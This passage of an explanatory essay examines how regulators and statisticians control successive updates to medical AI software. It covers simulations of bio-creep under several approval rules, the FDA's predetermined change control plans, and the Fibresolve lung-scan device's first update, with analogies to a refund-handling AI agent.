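### The rules

The Fixed rule keeps the first version in use forever. Baseline tests each proposal against that first version at the 5% level. Reset uses last-version comparison, testing each proposal at the same level against the most recently approved version. Between two clearances, the FDA's rule for cleared devices resembles Baseline.

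A fourth rule, aACP-BAC, requires a proposal to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far. (The letters stand for "automatic algorithmic change protocol" and "bad approval count".) A bad approval is one that fails this standard for any earlier approved version. The rule limits the expected number of bad approvals in a window of time, which was 15 periods in the simulations:

E[bad approvals in the window] ≤ Σₜ αₜ ≤ α

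Here αₜ is the largest chance of error the rule allows for the proposal made in period *t*, and the sum covers the proposals in the window. Feng, Emerson and Simon set the total, α, at 0.2. If the rule divided this evenly over 15 proposals, each would get about 0.013, roughly a quarter of what Baseline and Reset allow for every test. The rule uses part of the total when it starts testing a proposal and recovers that part when the proposal drops out of the window.

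The rule compares each proposal with several earlier versions in a fixed order, from oldest to newest, and stops at the first failure. It therefore does not need to divide αₜ further among the comparisons. A bad proposal can get through only if it wrongly passes the first comparison it should fail, and the chance of that is at most αₜ.

The limit applies to each window, not to the product's whole life. Over 200 periods, the budget would allow an expected total of between two and three bad approvals. An unlimited window would give a lifetime guarantee, but the rule would never recover the budget it used, and eventually it could approve almost nothing.

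The three rules that allow updates also differ in the minimum performance they require. Under Baseline, the minimum is fixed at the original score minus 0.05. Under Reset, it is the current score minus 0.05, so it falls whenever performance does. Under aACP-BAC, it is the best score of any approved version minus 0.05, so it can only rise. Under all three rules, a chance error in a test can still let through a version that performs below the minimum.

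### What each rule let through

Feng, Emerson and Simon ran each simulation 50 times. In the first, a developer proposed the alternating updates described above, one in each of 200 periods. The data started at 200 observations per period and grew by ten each period. In the second, which lasted 100 periods, the proposals improved for 15 periods, then alternated between ten periods of worsening and ten of improving. The table gives averages, and the count of approved versions includes the original.

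| Rule | Gradual decline: versions approved | Final specificity / sensitivity | Rise, then fluctuation: versions approved | Final specificity / sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1.00 | 0.787 / 0.788 | 1.00 | 0.697 / 0.697 |
| Baseline | 2.22 | 0.778 / 0.779 | 43.36 | 0.749 / 0.749 |
| Reset | 9.86 | 0.719 / 0.715 | 3.74 | 0.801 / 0.801 |
| aACP-BAC | 1.96 | 0.781 / 0.778 | 2.94 | 0.799 / 0.799 |

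In the first simulation, Reset approved almost nine updates and lost about 0.07 on both measures. The hand calculation gives a somewhat smaller loss, about 0.055 for nine updates. Baseline and aACP-BAC each approved about one update, which fits the earlier table, where only the first update is acceptable compared with the original.

With a larger sample of patients, Reset would have approved more of these updates and the software would have declined faster. Each update is acceptable compared with its predecessor, and most failed only because a gain of 0.0125 is hard to detect. An organisation that responds to worries about drift by testing each step more thoroughly could therefore make the drift worse.

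The second simulation reverses the order. Baseline finished at 0.749 on both measures and Reset at 0.801. Once the software had improved well beyond the original, Baseline kept approving versions worse than the current one, as long as they were better than the original. It approved 42 updates on average, and the software improved and worsened with the proposals. Reset approved fewer than three and kept most of the early gains.

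Whether this counts as a failure of Baseline depends on the rule's purpose. The final version under Baseline was still clearly better than the original, which scored 0.697. If the aim is to keep a product from becoming worse than the one the reviewers assessed, Baseline succeeded. If patients should also keep the benefit of later improvements, the floor has to rise with those improvements, as it does under aACP-BAC. That rule came within 0.002 of Reset in the second simulation and avoided Reset's decline in the first.

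aACP-BAC is slower to adopt good updates. In a third simulation, the developer retrained the same model on a growing set of data, so most proposals were improvements. All the rules except Fixed ended at about 0.95 on both measures, but they took different amounts of time to get there. Over the whole period, average specificity was 0.858 under aACP-BAC, 0.879 under Reset and 0.928 under a rule that approved everything. In a fourth simulation, with large and frequent improvements, the averages were 0.753, 0.770 and 0.790. Patients diagnosed in the meantime bear that cost.

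To recover some of the speed, Feng, Emerson and Simon also tried a variant that adds to the error budget whenever a new version proves superior to an earlier benchmark. They gave no credit for the number of approvals, because a developer could inflate it by switching back and forth between two versions that are acceptable replacements for each other. The variant did slightly better than aACP-BAC when improvements were large and about the same elsewhere. Anyone who wants an agent to earn autonomy through its record must likewise choose what to count, since a long list of harmless changes is easy to produce.

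These results come from a small number of simulated runs. aACP-BAC made no bad approvals in the first simulation, but with only 50 runs, the true share of runs with a bad approval could still be as high as about 6%. The declining sequence was designed to cause bio-creep, so it doesn't show how often real developers would produce such a sequence. Feng, Emerson and Simon list innocent ways it could happen, such as a manufacturer using fewer measurements to make its software cheaper, or repeatedly fitting it too closely to its training data. The way small losses add up over successive updates doesn't depend on the simulation.

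### When conditions change

These results assume that the patients stay the same. Feng, Emerson and Simon also simulated versions whose performance rises and falls in waves. Each proposal was worse than the current version on average. When the waves moved together, so that the proposal was always worse, aACP-BAC made almost no mistakes. When the waves were half a cycle apart, the proposal was better at some moments, and the rule approved 0.82 updates per run. The approved version ended with a specificity of 0.632 and a sensitivity of 0.633, compared with 0.772 and 0.773 for the unchanged original.

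The rule failed because it relies on past data to predict future performance. Evidence accumulated while the proposal was doing well and the current version badly, but by the time the evidence was strong enough for approval, their relative performance was about to reverse. The final figures overstate the damage because the last period happened to be a good one for the original. Averaged over the whole run, specificity was 0.687 under the rule and 0.711 for the original.

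The refund shop could make the same mistake. Suppose it audits the agent from January to March, when fraud is rare, and raises the limit in time for the holiday season. The audit may be accurate but provide little information about December. In the journal version, Feng, Emerson and Simon recommend that users of such a rule track the scores of all earlier proposals and check that their ranking stays stable. This check would have revealed the problem in the simulation, but it would not reveal a kind of fraud that nobody has tried yet.

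They also doubt that automatic rules should run indefinitely. No rule in the study could control errors forever and still approve good updates quickly. They suggest that human experts comprehensively analyze the software every couple of years, with an automatic rule approving updates in between. The experts would have to judge the software afresh, because comparing it only with its predecessor would recreate the FDA's chains of predicates at a slower pace. In their *Rejoinder to Discussions* (2021), a reply to other statisticians, the three agreed that their work needed substantial extensions before anyone could tell whether such rules are safe in practice.

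In *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, Feng (2020) addressed changing conditions. The software in her study may abstain from a prediction for a fixed penalty δ, which could represent the time of a doctor who reads the scan instead. Her method runs several approval strategies side by side, from approving everything to always abstaining. After each period, it reduces the influence of strategies that did badly by multiplying each strategy's weight by exp(−λ × loss), where λ sets the speed of learning, and rescaling the weights to sum to one.

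If conditions change only a limited amount between periods, the method can keep the average loss below δ plus a margin. Feng tested it in four simulated settings. Repeated hypothesis tests did well when conditions were stable but badly when conditions shifted after each approved update. Only her method, with 12 strategies to choose from, matched or beat the best single strategy in all four settings.

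She also tested her method on the records of more than 40,000 intensive-care patients from 2009 to 2019. Without updates, the model's loss rose from 0.08 to 0.10 over the decade, while her method kept the average loss at about 0.08. Approving every update blindly did better, at 0.075, so these records were a poor test of protection against bad updates.

The refund agent's equivalent of abstaining is to pass a doubtful case to a member of staff. However, the guarantee applies to an average, so it allows a rare large loss if the other periods are good. It also requires someone to establish the right answer for a sample of cases in every period.

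*Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) treats model maintenance as a repeated decision whether to leave the model alone, correct its probability estimates, retrain it, or both retrain and correct it. It counts retraining as five times as costly as a correction, partly because of the extra governance work. Each decision relies on outcomes already known, so the response to a change in conditions always comes after the change.

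*SHIFT-JEV* (2026) applies an approval test to decision systems built on large language models. It compares a candidate with the current model on cases where one is right and the other wrong, and accepts the candidate only if it is right convincingly more often. A candidate that is no better has at most a 10% chance of acceptance. Like Reset, the test compares each candidate with the last version, but it allows no margin, so being nearly as good is not enough. Under stable conditions, overall accuracy can then decline only through mistaken acceptances. These can add up: if the tests are independent, ten candidates that are no better have up to a 65% chance of producing at least one.

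*Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) describes a method with a lifetime guarantee for AI systems that analyse studies, for instance to decide whether two forms of a drug reach the body in equivalent amounts. Before each update is used, a validator runs the new version on simulated studies in which the correct answer is "not equivalent" and measures how often it wrongly declares equivalence. This error rate must stay at or below a fixed level in every simulated scenario. The level doesn't depend on how the previous version performed, so a series of slightly worse versions can't loosen the standard.

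The target is an error rate of 5% per decision, and the method allows a 0.5% chance of ever putting a bad version into use. Each version therefore has to meet a slightly stricter level of 4.52%, since 0.005 + 0.995 × 0.0452 is about 0.05. The chances of error for all the updates add up to no more than 0.5%, so later updates get very small shares. Feng, Emerson and Simon rejected an unlimited window for that reason, but their rule has to wait for real patients, whereas a validator can simulate more studies. However, the guarantee depends on how good the simulated scenarios are, and future fraud against a shop would be much harder to simulate than a drug trial.

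### Accuracy and the cost of an error

Feng, Emerson and Simon hold the software's intended use constant and measure whether its answers are right. They exclude software whose output changes the outcome it predicts, for instance by recommending a treatment. A change in an agent's autonomy usually affects what happens after a wrong answer, but it may leave the error rate unchanged.

A rule against bio-creep protects only the qualities that someone has chosen to measure. Suppose the shop measures the share of valid claims that the refund agent pays and the share of invalid claims that it refuses. Both shares may stay the same or even improve when the shop raises the agent's limit from $50 to $298. The changes could then pass under Baseline, Reset and aACP-BAC, even though a mistaken refund can now cost about six times as much.

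The shop could also measure the expected monthly loss and the number of requests that the agent handles without staff. Each raise would then resemble the updates in the first simulation, improving one measure and slightly worsening the other. If the margin is $100 a month and each raise adds $90 of expected loss, ten raises would all pass under Reset, adding $900 in total. Under Baseline, the second raise would fail because it would bring the total to $180. The logic of the rules therefore carries over to autonomy, but the accuracy figures from the simulations don't show how large such losses would be or how well anyone could estimate them.

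Greater autonomy can also remove the data that the rules need. Feng, Emerson and Simon mention a blood test for cancer whose accuracy may become impossible to measure after approval, because its results affect what patients and doctors do next. While staff still decide on large refunds, the shop can compare the agent's proposals with their decisions. Once the agent decides alone, the shop can't make that comparison unless it pays someone to keep judging a sample of cases independently.

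## What an FDA predetermined change control plan contains

A manufacturer that expects to keep changing its device can ask the FDA to review the changes in advance by including a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) in its application to sell the device. The plan lists the intended changes, the tests each change must pass and the risks involved. If the FDA authorises the device together with the plan, the manufacturer may later make the listed changes without applying again, as long as it follows the plan. Plans are optional, and they cover only changes that would otherwise need a new application.

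### From a discussion paper to a statute

The FDA had already used the idea for simpler changes. Jessica Paulsen, an FDA digital health official, gave an example in the FDA's *Draft Guidance* (2024), a webinar for manufacturers. A manufacturer can extend a product's expiry date without a new 510(k) if it later tests the product with the method that the FDA reviewed in the cleared application.

In April 2019, the FDA proposed a similar arrangement for medical software that learns from data. The discussion paper containing this proposal led to Feng, Emerson and Simon's simulations. According to the Federal Register, Congress gave the FDA express power to authorise such plans in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section covers every type of device and took effect without further FDA rules.

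Under the U.S. Code, the FDA may clear a plan in a 510(k) if the device is safe and effective without the planned changes and would remain substantially equivalent to its predicate. A manufacturer therefore can't sell a faulty device on the promise that a later update will fix it. The FDA may also set performance requirements for the planned changes. Congress didn't limit how many changes a plan may contain or how large they may be, so the FDA has to judge both case by case.

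The FDA published draft guidance on plans for AI devices in April 2023 and the final version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in December 2024. Its recommendations bind manufacturers only where they restate a law or regulation. In the final version, the FDA widened the scope from machine learning to AI in general, specified which types of application can include a plan and asked for more information for users. The law firm King & Spalding still found the two versions largely consistent.

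The current edition is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which the National Law Review dates to 18 August 2025. The FDA's web page for it lists no differences from the December 2024 text. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), a law firm's summary of the new edition, describes the same three parts of a plan and places the flowchart and six worked examples on the same pages as in 2024. Any differences are therefore probably small, although even a small change of wording could matter to a particular manufacturer.

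In August 2024, the FDA also published draft guidance on plans for all types of device. Kathryn Drzewiecki, another FDA official, said in *Final Guidance* (2025), the agency's January 2025 webinar on plans for AI devices, that this guidance was still a draft and not for implementation, but that manufacturers could already submit plans for any device because section 515C was in force. The draft, which the consultancy Innolitics reproduces in *2024 Draft FDA Guidance*, gives an example from antibiotic testing, where manufacturers may use plans to update the criteria for interpreting their tests when the FDA changes those criteria on its website.

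### The changes a plan may list

In the December 2024 edition, the FDA divides a plan into three parts. The first, the description of modifications, lists each planned change and the reason for it. The FDA recommends listing a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. Paulsen told manufacturers not to list every change they might make, because the FDA may be unable to judge a plan that covers too many aspects of a device.

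For each change, the manufacturer states how often it expects to make updates, whether they will be the same everywhere or differ between hospitals or patients, and whether a person will put each one into use or the software will do so automatically. For automatic updates, the FDA suggests setting boundaries on how far the software may change. The refund shop's $150 ceiling would be such a boundary.

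The FDA considers three types of change generally suitable:

- retraining the model on new data of the same kind to improve its performance
- accepting data from new sources, such as another make of scanner, or in limited cases new types of data, such as the patient's age
- adapting the software to a group of patients for whom the manufacturer previously had too little data, provided that the original authorisation already covered them

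Every planned change must stay within the device's intended use. Most should also keep the indications for use unchanged. These describe in more detail the condition and patients the device is for. The FDA believes it would struggle to judge in advance whether a device would remain safe after most changes to these indications. It might make an exception for a change that lets people use the device with another compatible component.

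### The tests and what happens when a change fails

The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each change. It has four components. The FDA suggests including a table that links each planned change to the methods that apply to it.

The first component is data management. The manufacturer describes how it will collect new data, determine the right answer for each case and keep the test data away from the developers. The test data should generally come from different hospitals than the training data. If the manufacturer plans to reuse test data, the FDA asks how it will prevent developers from learning too much about the data, because they could then fit the model to the test without improving it for patients.

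Under retraining practices, the manufacturer specifies which parts of the software may change and what triggers retraining, such as a certain amount of new data or a shift in the data over time. Under performance evaluation, it sets the study design, measures, statistical tests and acceptance criteria. It also has to check that an improvement in one area hasn't made the device worse in another.

The FDA recommends testing each new version against both the original device and the last modified version. A manufacturer that does this can detect the gradual decline and the loss of later improvements seen in Feng, Emerson and Simon's simulations. But the FDA doesn't say that every plan must reject an update that is worse than the last version, so whether a plan does depends on the acceptance criteria the manufacturer proposes.

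The last component, update procedures, covers how the manufacturer delivers the new version to users, protects it against cyberattacks and monitors the device afterwards. The FDA also asks whether the manufacturer has criteria for returning to an earlier version.

If a change misses an acceptance criterion, the manufacturer must record the failure and not make the change, a commitment the FDA recommends for every protocol. It may repeat the test if it investigates and finds that the failure had a cause unrelated to the plan, perhaps broken test equipment. The manufacturer does this investigation itself, so it could misuse the exception to give a bad version another chance to pass. The FDA also sets no general limit on how many retrained versions a manufacturer may test until one passes.

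### Assessing changes together

The manufacturer sets out the plan's benefits and risks in the impact assessment. For each planned change, it compares a device that has only that change with the unmodified device. It then describes how the changes affect one another and their cumulative effect. Under the FDA's recommendations, reviewers therefore consider the combined effects before the manufacturer makes the first change.

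If the refund shop proposed raising its limits on refund amount, hourly rate and unattended hours in one plan, it would have to show its reviewers at the start how the increases together would affect the maximum payout.

However, the number of combinations of changes grows quickly. A manufacturer with three optional changes can produce seven modified versions of its device, and one with ten can produce 1,023, without retraining anything twice. The FDA doesn't ask for a separate test of every combination, which is a good reason to keep plans short.

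A version with only some of the planned changes can be riskier than the version with all of them. Suppose the shop's plan includes a higher refund limit and a second fraud check. The two together may be safe, but a manufacturer is free not to make a planned change, so the shop could raise the limit and never add the check. The FDA's comparison of each change on its own would expose this risk, and the shop could avoid it by making the fraud check a condition of the higher limit. In a longer plan, though, a dangerous combination of three or four changes could go unnoticed unless someone looks for it.

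### A patient monitor inside and outside its plan

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is intensive care software that reads signals such as heart rhythm, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when a patient's condition becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms. Its plan requires a significant reduction in false alarms and sensitivity within a set non-inferiority margin of the original device.

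The FDA uses letters in place of numbers. If, for example, the original software detects 90% of genuine emergencies and the margin is two percentage points, the manufacturer has to show that the retrained software detects at least 88%. If it detects 890 of 1,000 emergencies, its measured sensitivity is 89%, but the 95% confidence interval extends down to about 87%, so the result isn't good enough. If it detects 8,900 of 10,000, the interval extends down only to about 88.4%, and the software passes.

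In the FDA's example, the retrained software meets both criteria, so the manufacturer doesn't need to apply to the FDA. It updates the labelling, informs users and records the change in its own files.

Because the margin is measured from the original device, the minimum stays at 88% no matter how many times the manufacturer retrains the software. If the manufacturer also compared false alarms with the original device's, a later version could lose some of the gains made by earlier versions and still pass, as happened under the Baseline rule in the simulations.

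The FDA then describes a change outside the plan. After another retraining, the software has the same sensitivity and false alarm rate as before, but it can now also predict that a patient will become unstable. The manufacturer wants to add this claim to the device's indications for use. It has to file a new application because the plan contains no method for testing predictions, so the FDA has never reviewed a way to verify the new claim.

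A change on the list can still need an application. Another of the FDA's examples is software that recommends ventilator settings, which a health worker enters into the machine. The plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model for patients with a particular condition, at the hospitals where this is useful. The manufacturer retrains it but can't use the protocol's method for establishing the right answers, so it uses another. It must apply again, however well the new model performs, because its test is not the one the FDA reviewed.

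The other examples follow the same pattern:

| Software | Change within the plan | Change that needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of skin lesions | Works on two more smartphones that meet the plan's minimum camera specifications | Uses a heat-sensing camera, or gives results directly to patients |
| Check of feeding tubes on chest X-rays | Detects more misplaced tubes and works with more X-ray machines | Also looks for air around the lungs |
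| Cancer imaging with a drug | Processes images 20% faster with equivalent accuracy | Uses a different dose of the drug |
| Help with ultrasound scans of the shoulder | Detects abnormalities more accurately | Claims better performance in a subset of children |

The new lung function is as accurate as the feeding-tube check, and the children in the ultrasound example already belong to the authorised population. The manufacturers still have to apply, because neither change was in the plan.

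### Departing from a plan and changing it

For each change, a manufacturer with a plan checks whether the plan lists the change and whether the work followed the protocol. If both are true, it records the change and releases it. Otherwise, it applies the FDA's ordinary test for changes to devices. If the plan lists the change but the manufacturer hasn't followed the protocol, it will usually need to submit a new application under this test, since plans contain only changes that would normally require one.

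The FDA calls it a deviation when a manufacturer doesn't or can't follow its plan. Releasing a version that missed its acceptance criteria would be a clear case. A manufacturer doesn't deviate by skipping a planned change, by filing an application when it could have used the plan, or by making a minor change that never needed an application. A deviation generally makes the device "adulterated and misbranded", so the manufacturer can't legally sell it. The FDA may seize the device or seek an injunction.

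Users should know from the start that the device has a change control plan and that updates may affect how it performs or how they should use it. The FDA recommends that manufacturers update the labelling as they make changes, giving the device's current performance, the data behind each change and how they made it. The labelling shouldn't describe changes that the user's version doesn't have yet. Without setting fixed requirements, the FDA also asks manufacturers to consider whether users can refuse an update, and whether they will learn if the new version would have given an earlier patient a meaningfully different result.

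The FDA expects most changes to the plan itself to need a new application, so a manufacturer generally can't loosen an acceptance criterion on its own. It submits the revised plan, preferably with the differences marked, and the FDA focuses its review on them. A manufacturer that wants to add a plan to a device already on sale also has to apply. If the FDA and the manufacturer can't agree on a plan, the manufacturer can withdraw it and the FDA may still authorise the device.

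A plan is tied to the version of the device that the FDA reviewed with it. At the January 2025 FDA webinar, Ayobami Adebowale, a policy analyst at the agency, explained that after a significant change outside the plan, the manufacturer must submit an application for the changed device and include a plan in it if it still wants one. If the old plan carried over, the manufacturer could use tests designed for one device to justify changes to a rather different one.

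### Which version other devices are compared with

Under section 515C(c), when the FDA compares a new device with a predicate, it must use the version of the predicate that it originally cleared or approved, not one that the manufacturer has since changed under a plan.

Suppose the FDA cleared the patient monitor with a sensitivity of 90%, and planned changes later lower this to 88% in return for fewer false alarms. A competitor then applies to sell a monitor with a sensitivity of 86%. If the reviewers accept a difference of two points (the FDA sets no general limit), the competitor's monitor would pass a comparison with the changed device. But section 515C(c) requires a comparison with the version cleared at 90%, so the planned changes don't lower the standard for the competitor, and the difference of four points is too large.

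The rule also keeps planned improvements from raising the standard. If the first manufacturer uses its plan to reach 95%, the competitor still only has to match the 90% version.

Section 515C(c) removes only the additional loss that planned changes would cause between clearances. It doesn't prevent predicate creep from repeated clearances.

The protection also lasts only until the changed device is next cleared, because that clearance can set a new baseline for other devices. Suppose the first manufacturer adds a feature outside its plan and files a new 510(k) for the monitor, which now has a sensitivity of 88%. If the FDA clears it, other manufacturers can use this version as a predicate, and the competitor's device at 86% passes after all. The FDA asks for a summary of the planned changes in the new application and considers how the device now performs, but it doesn't intend to review again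 whether those changes were adequate.

Brown and Szewczyk advise manufacturers to consider timing later applications so that an updated device can become a predicate. An improved device may be a better standard for its successors than the old one, so this isn't an abuse, but it does make the quality of the review of those later applications important.

The refund shop could apply the rule in section 515C(c) if it introduced a second agent. If the first agent's plan had raised its limit from $50 to $122, the reviewers would compare the new agent with the first one at $50. The shop couldn't use the $122 limit as a precedent until someone had fully reassessed the first agent.

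### Objections to approving changes in advance

When the FDA authorises a plan, the retrained software doesn't exist yet, so reviewers can't examine its results. The FDA reasons that the manufacturer will still produce the information it would otherwise have submitted, using methods the reviewers have approved, and will keep it on file. This is persuasive for a new smartphone, because the plan can specify what the camera must do and a test can determine whether it does. It is less persuasive when a change could cause harm that none of the planned tests measures. In an ordinary review, an FDA employee might notice something odd in the results before patients are affected, but under a plan only the manufacturer looks at them in time.

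To make up for this, the FDA relies on the manufacturer's quality system, meaning its internal procedures for designing, testing and documenting devices. For devices that need premarket approval, the FDA must refuse the plan if it finds that the manufacturer's methods or controls break the quality rules. In a 510(k), it may withhold clearance if violations are substantially likely to create a serious risk to health. These powers give manufacturers a strong reason to keep good procedures, but they don't provide an independent check of each update.

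A plan can also become outdated. Patients and treatments change, and a criterion that was sensible when the FDA authorised it may no longer be enough. Feng, Emerson and Simon suggested periodic expert review. The FDA instead asks manufacturers how they will keep their data relevant, monitor the device and respond to new risks. It sets no general expiry date for plans, so a manufacturer that never needs another application could follow the same plan for as long as it sells the device. An organisation that used such a plan for an AI agent could easily add an expiry date.

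Manufacturers have pressed for more freedom. Some commenters on the draft guidance wanted the FDA to accept more types of change. At the January 2025 webinar, James Domine, from industry, asked why companies couldn't establish a plan through a special 510(k), a type of application for changes to a manufacturer's own device. Paulsen answered that this might be difficult because the FDA needs so much information to review a first plan, but that a special 510(k) could suit later changes to the plan. Her caution seems right, because the first review is the main chance to stop a bad series of updates before it begins.

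It is also unclear how well the approach suits generative AI, which produces text or images instead of a fixed set of answers. Amir Khan of the FDA confirmed at the webinar that the guidance covers devices that use it but has no specific recommendations for them. He advised manufacturers to discuss their plans with the agency first. The refund agent would raise the same difficulty. The shop can easily require fewer than five errors in 1,000 ordinary refunds, but writing an acceptance criterion for how the agent responds to a customer trying to trick it would be much harder.

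## What the FDA has authorized through change plans

Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) searched FDA databases and found 794 AI-enabled devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, of which only 43 (5.4%) had a change plan. They published the results in a research letter, *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans*, which Eglovitch (2026) summarises in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*.

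*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports a much higher share for 2024 alone. That year, 28 of 168 devices (16.7%) had a plan, and 15 of the 28 were in radiology. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* (2026), a preprint, found 34 radiology AI devices with a plan, 22 of them cleared in 2025.

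These figures are inconsistent. If the FDA authorised 28 plans in 2024 and at least 22 in 2025, the total for the three years can't be 43. And if only 12 of the radiology plans date from outside 2025, there can't have been 15 in 2024. The researchers may have defined an AI device differently, but the FDA's own records also cause confusion. Its public database has a yes-or-no field for an authorised plan, but for 9 of the 34 devices in the radiology preprint, discrepancies between the database and the device's public summary had to be resolved by hand. Even on the highest count, five in six new AI devices had no plan.

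It isn't clear why so few manufacturers use change plans. According to Eglovitch, Dabek and colleagues found the process generally accessible to manufacturers with different levels of experience and concluded that there must be unidentified barriers. One possible barrier is that a plan covers only changes the manufacturer can foresee when it applies. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, a paper on European rules, notes that makers of innovative AI devices often can't foresee their changes. The FDA still seems committed to the approach. It recently denied a petition to exempt computer-aided detection software from 510(k) review, which suggests, according to the radiology preprint, that the agency prefers to manage later changes through change plans.

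Most of the planned changes to radiology software involve retraining it on new data, making it compatible with more equipment, or optimising its algorithm.

### The plan for Fibresolve

Fibresolve, made by the Californian company Imvaria, analyses CT scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. It reports either that a scan suggests the disease or that the result is inconclusive. The FDA authorised it in 2024 through a De Novo request, the route for a new kind of device with no predicate.

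The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve* describes the agency's considerable doubts about the device. On the 137 thin-slice scans that best matched the intended use, Fibresolve detected 55% of patients with the disease and wrongly flagged 18% of the others. More than four in ten of its positive results were wrong. The FDA still saw a "small probable benefit", provided that specialists from several fields discussed each case. Without that discussion, a patient with another lung disease might receive the wrong treatment or miss one that could cure them. Because the test scans dated from 2005 to 2018, the FDA also required a study on modern scans after the device went on sale.

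Imvaria applied in June 2025 to add a change plan, and the FDA (2025) cleared it a little over four months later. The plan allows three kinds of change:

- a new model architecture
- new training data
- extra inputs, such as the patient's age, sex and lung-function results, as long as the software keeps its original inputs

The same tests apply to all three. Imvaria must compare the new version with "the prior version" and use the statistical standards from the original authorisation. The new version's performance must be non-inferior, but the FDA's public summary doesn't give the margin.

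Imvaria's researchers later published it. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*, describe an update made under the plan and give the margin as ten percentage points. (They date the plan to the original authorisation, whereas the FDA's summary describes the 2025 application as the one that added it.)

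### The first update

Version 2 of Fibresolve combines the original model with a new one that also considers age, sex and lung capacity. If any of these is missing, the software uses version 1. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues ran both versions on the 300 patients from the original study, 83 of whom had the disease.

| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
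|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease detected | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Other patients correctly not flagged | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) |

To pass, version 2 had to show that it was less than ten points worse on each measure, and it did so easily. The two versions disagreed on only ten patients, and version 2 was right about eight of them. The improvement is too small to distinguish from chance, but the plan didn't require an improvement.

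The test has weaknesses. Imvaria's chief executive co-wrote the paper, and the company reused the patients from the original study. Reusing them helps in comparing two versions, since each patient serves as their own control. But the scans are the same old ones as in 2024, so the result doesn't address the FDA's doubts about modern equipment. Later versions may also fit these 300 patients too closely if Imvaria keeps reusing them.

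Ten points is a wide margin for software that detects 41% of cases. A version that detected only 32% would be within it and could pass if tested on enough patients. For version 2, the prior version was also the original, so it made no difference which one Imvaria used for comparison. From version 3 onwards, if the plan requires only a comparison with the prior version, each update could lose almost ten more points, as under the Reset rule in Feng, Emerson and Simon's simulations.

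A fixed minimum would prevent this. According to Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues, an update must also meet the original study's targets of sensitivity above 30% and specificity above 80%. If both minimums apply to every update, sensitivity can't fall much below 30% no matter how many updates Imvaria makes.

But according to the FDA, the original sensitivity target required Fibresolve to be non-inferior to a panel of five experts, who detected only 13% of the patients with the disease under strict diagnostic criteria. The FDA objected at the time, because comparing sensitivity with the experts and specificity with a fixed number favoured the device on both measures. If the plan reuses the original targets unchanged, it has the same flaw. The reviewers may have corrected it in 2025, but the public summary doesn't show whether they did.

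### What outsiders can check

The FDA recommends that public summaries describe the planned changes, the tests, the performance a new version must reach and how users will learn of updates. Manufacturers may leave out trade secrets. They may also file a short statement instead of a public summary, but should then send the information about the plan to anyone who asks.

Many summaries fall short of this. Eglovitch reports that 90% of the plans Dabek and colleagues examined had a public list of changes and 83% had a public protocol for testing them. Only 72% had a public impact assessment, so outsiders are least likely to see the part that covers the combined effect of the changes. Among the plans that said how users would be notified, 70% used changes to the labelling or instructions and 33% used messages in the software.

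The radiology preprint scored each plan's public documentation out of eight, with an average of five and a range from zero to eight. It found no public account of continuous performance monitoring or of what decline in performance would trigger retraining. The full plans may contain both, since the researchers could score only what was public. But a hospital deciding whether to accept updates automatically has the same limited information.

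Both studies examined documents, so they don't show whether devices got better or worse after updates under a plan. The FDA's adverse event reports are unlikely to show this either. *AEGIS*, a proposal for monitoring medical AI after it goes on sale, points out that these reports can't capture a gradual loss of accuracy, because such a loss isn't a reportable event. The study on modern scans that the FDA required for Fibresolve could provide better evidence, at least for that device, if Imvaria reports the results separately for each version.

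### Decisions that clinicians make

Fibresolve's plan does not transfer any decision from clinicians to the software. The product's indications for use still require qualified specialists to apply their own judgement, as they did before the FDA cleared the plan. The usual changes in radiology plans affect how well software works or which equipment it accepts, and none of these changes alone takes a decision away from a clinician. The other plans could still include an exception, because the researchers graded how well manufacturers documented their plans, not how each change affected the clinician's role.

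For devices cleared through a 510(k), the legal bar on new intended uses makes such an exception unlikely. The FDA expects to review a plan mainly after it has found that the device's intended use matches the predicate's. The obstacle is especially clear for Fibresolve because the regulation defining its device type describes the output as additional information for a wider diagnostic process. Software that made the diagnosis alone would be a different type of device.

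The FDA's hypothetical skin-lesion software, whose manufacturer had to apply again before giving results directly to patients, supports the same reading.

However, this bar comes from the rule that changes must stay within the device's intended use, and the FDA's guidance on plans has no separate rule about autonomy. Paulsen told manufacturers at the FDA webinar in January 2025 that the guidance didn't list every acceptable change and that each device's review team would decide. For a device that goes through premarket approval, which involves no predicate, the intended-use rule seems to rest mostly on guidance, so a manufacturer could at least ask for an exception. If one has asked and been refused, the public may never know, because a manufacturer can withdraw a plan and still have the device authorised.

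IDx-DR, the best-known example of software authorised to decide without a specialist, received that authority through its own application. It examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes to determine whether a primary-care clinic should refer the patient, without an eye specialist interpreting the photographs. This was its intended use in the De Novo request that the FDA granted in April 2018, so the reviewers could judge whether it was accurate enough for that role. It had the role from the start rather than gaining it through updates after beginning as an assistant to specialists.

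In Fibresolve's update, version 2 flagged 38 patients on the thin-slice scans, 15 of whom didn't have the disease. That is slightly better than version 1, so it is good enough under the plan, but it would be a poor basis for letting the software diagnose patients alone. A non-inferiority test can show that a new version is about as good as the old one in the same role, but not that either version would be safe in a role with less supervision.

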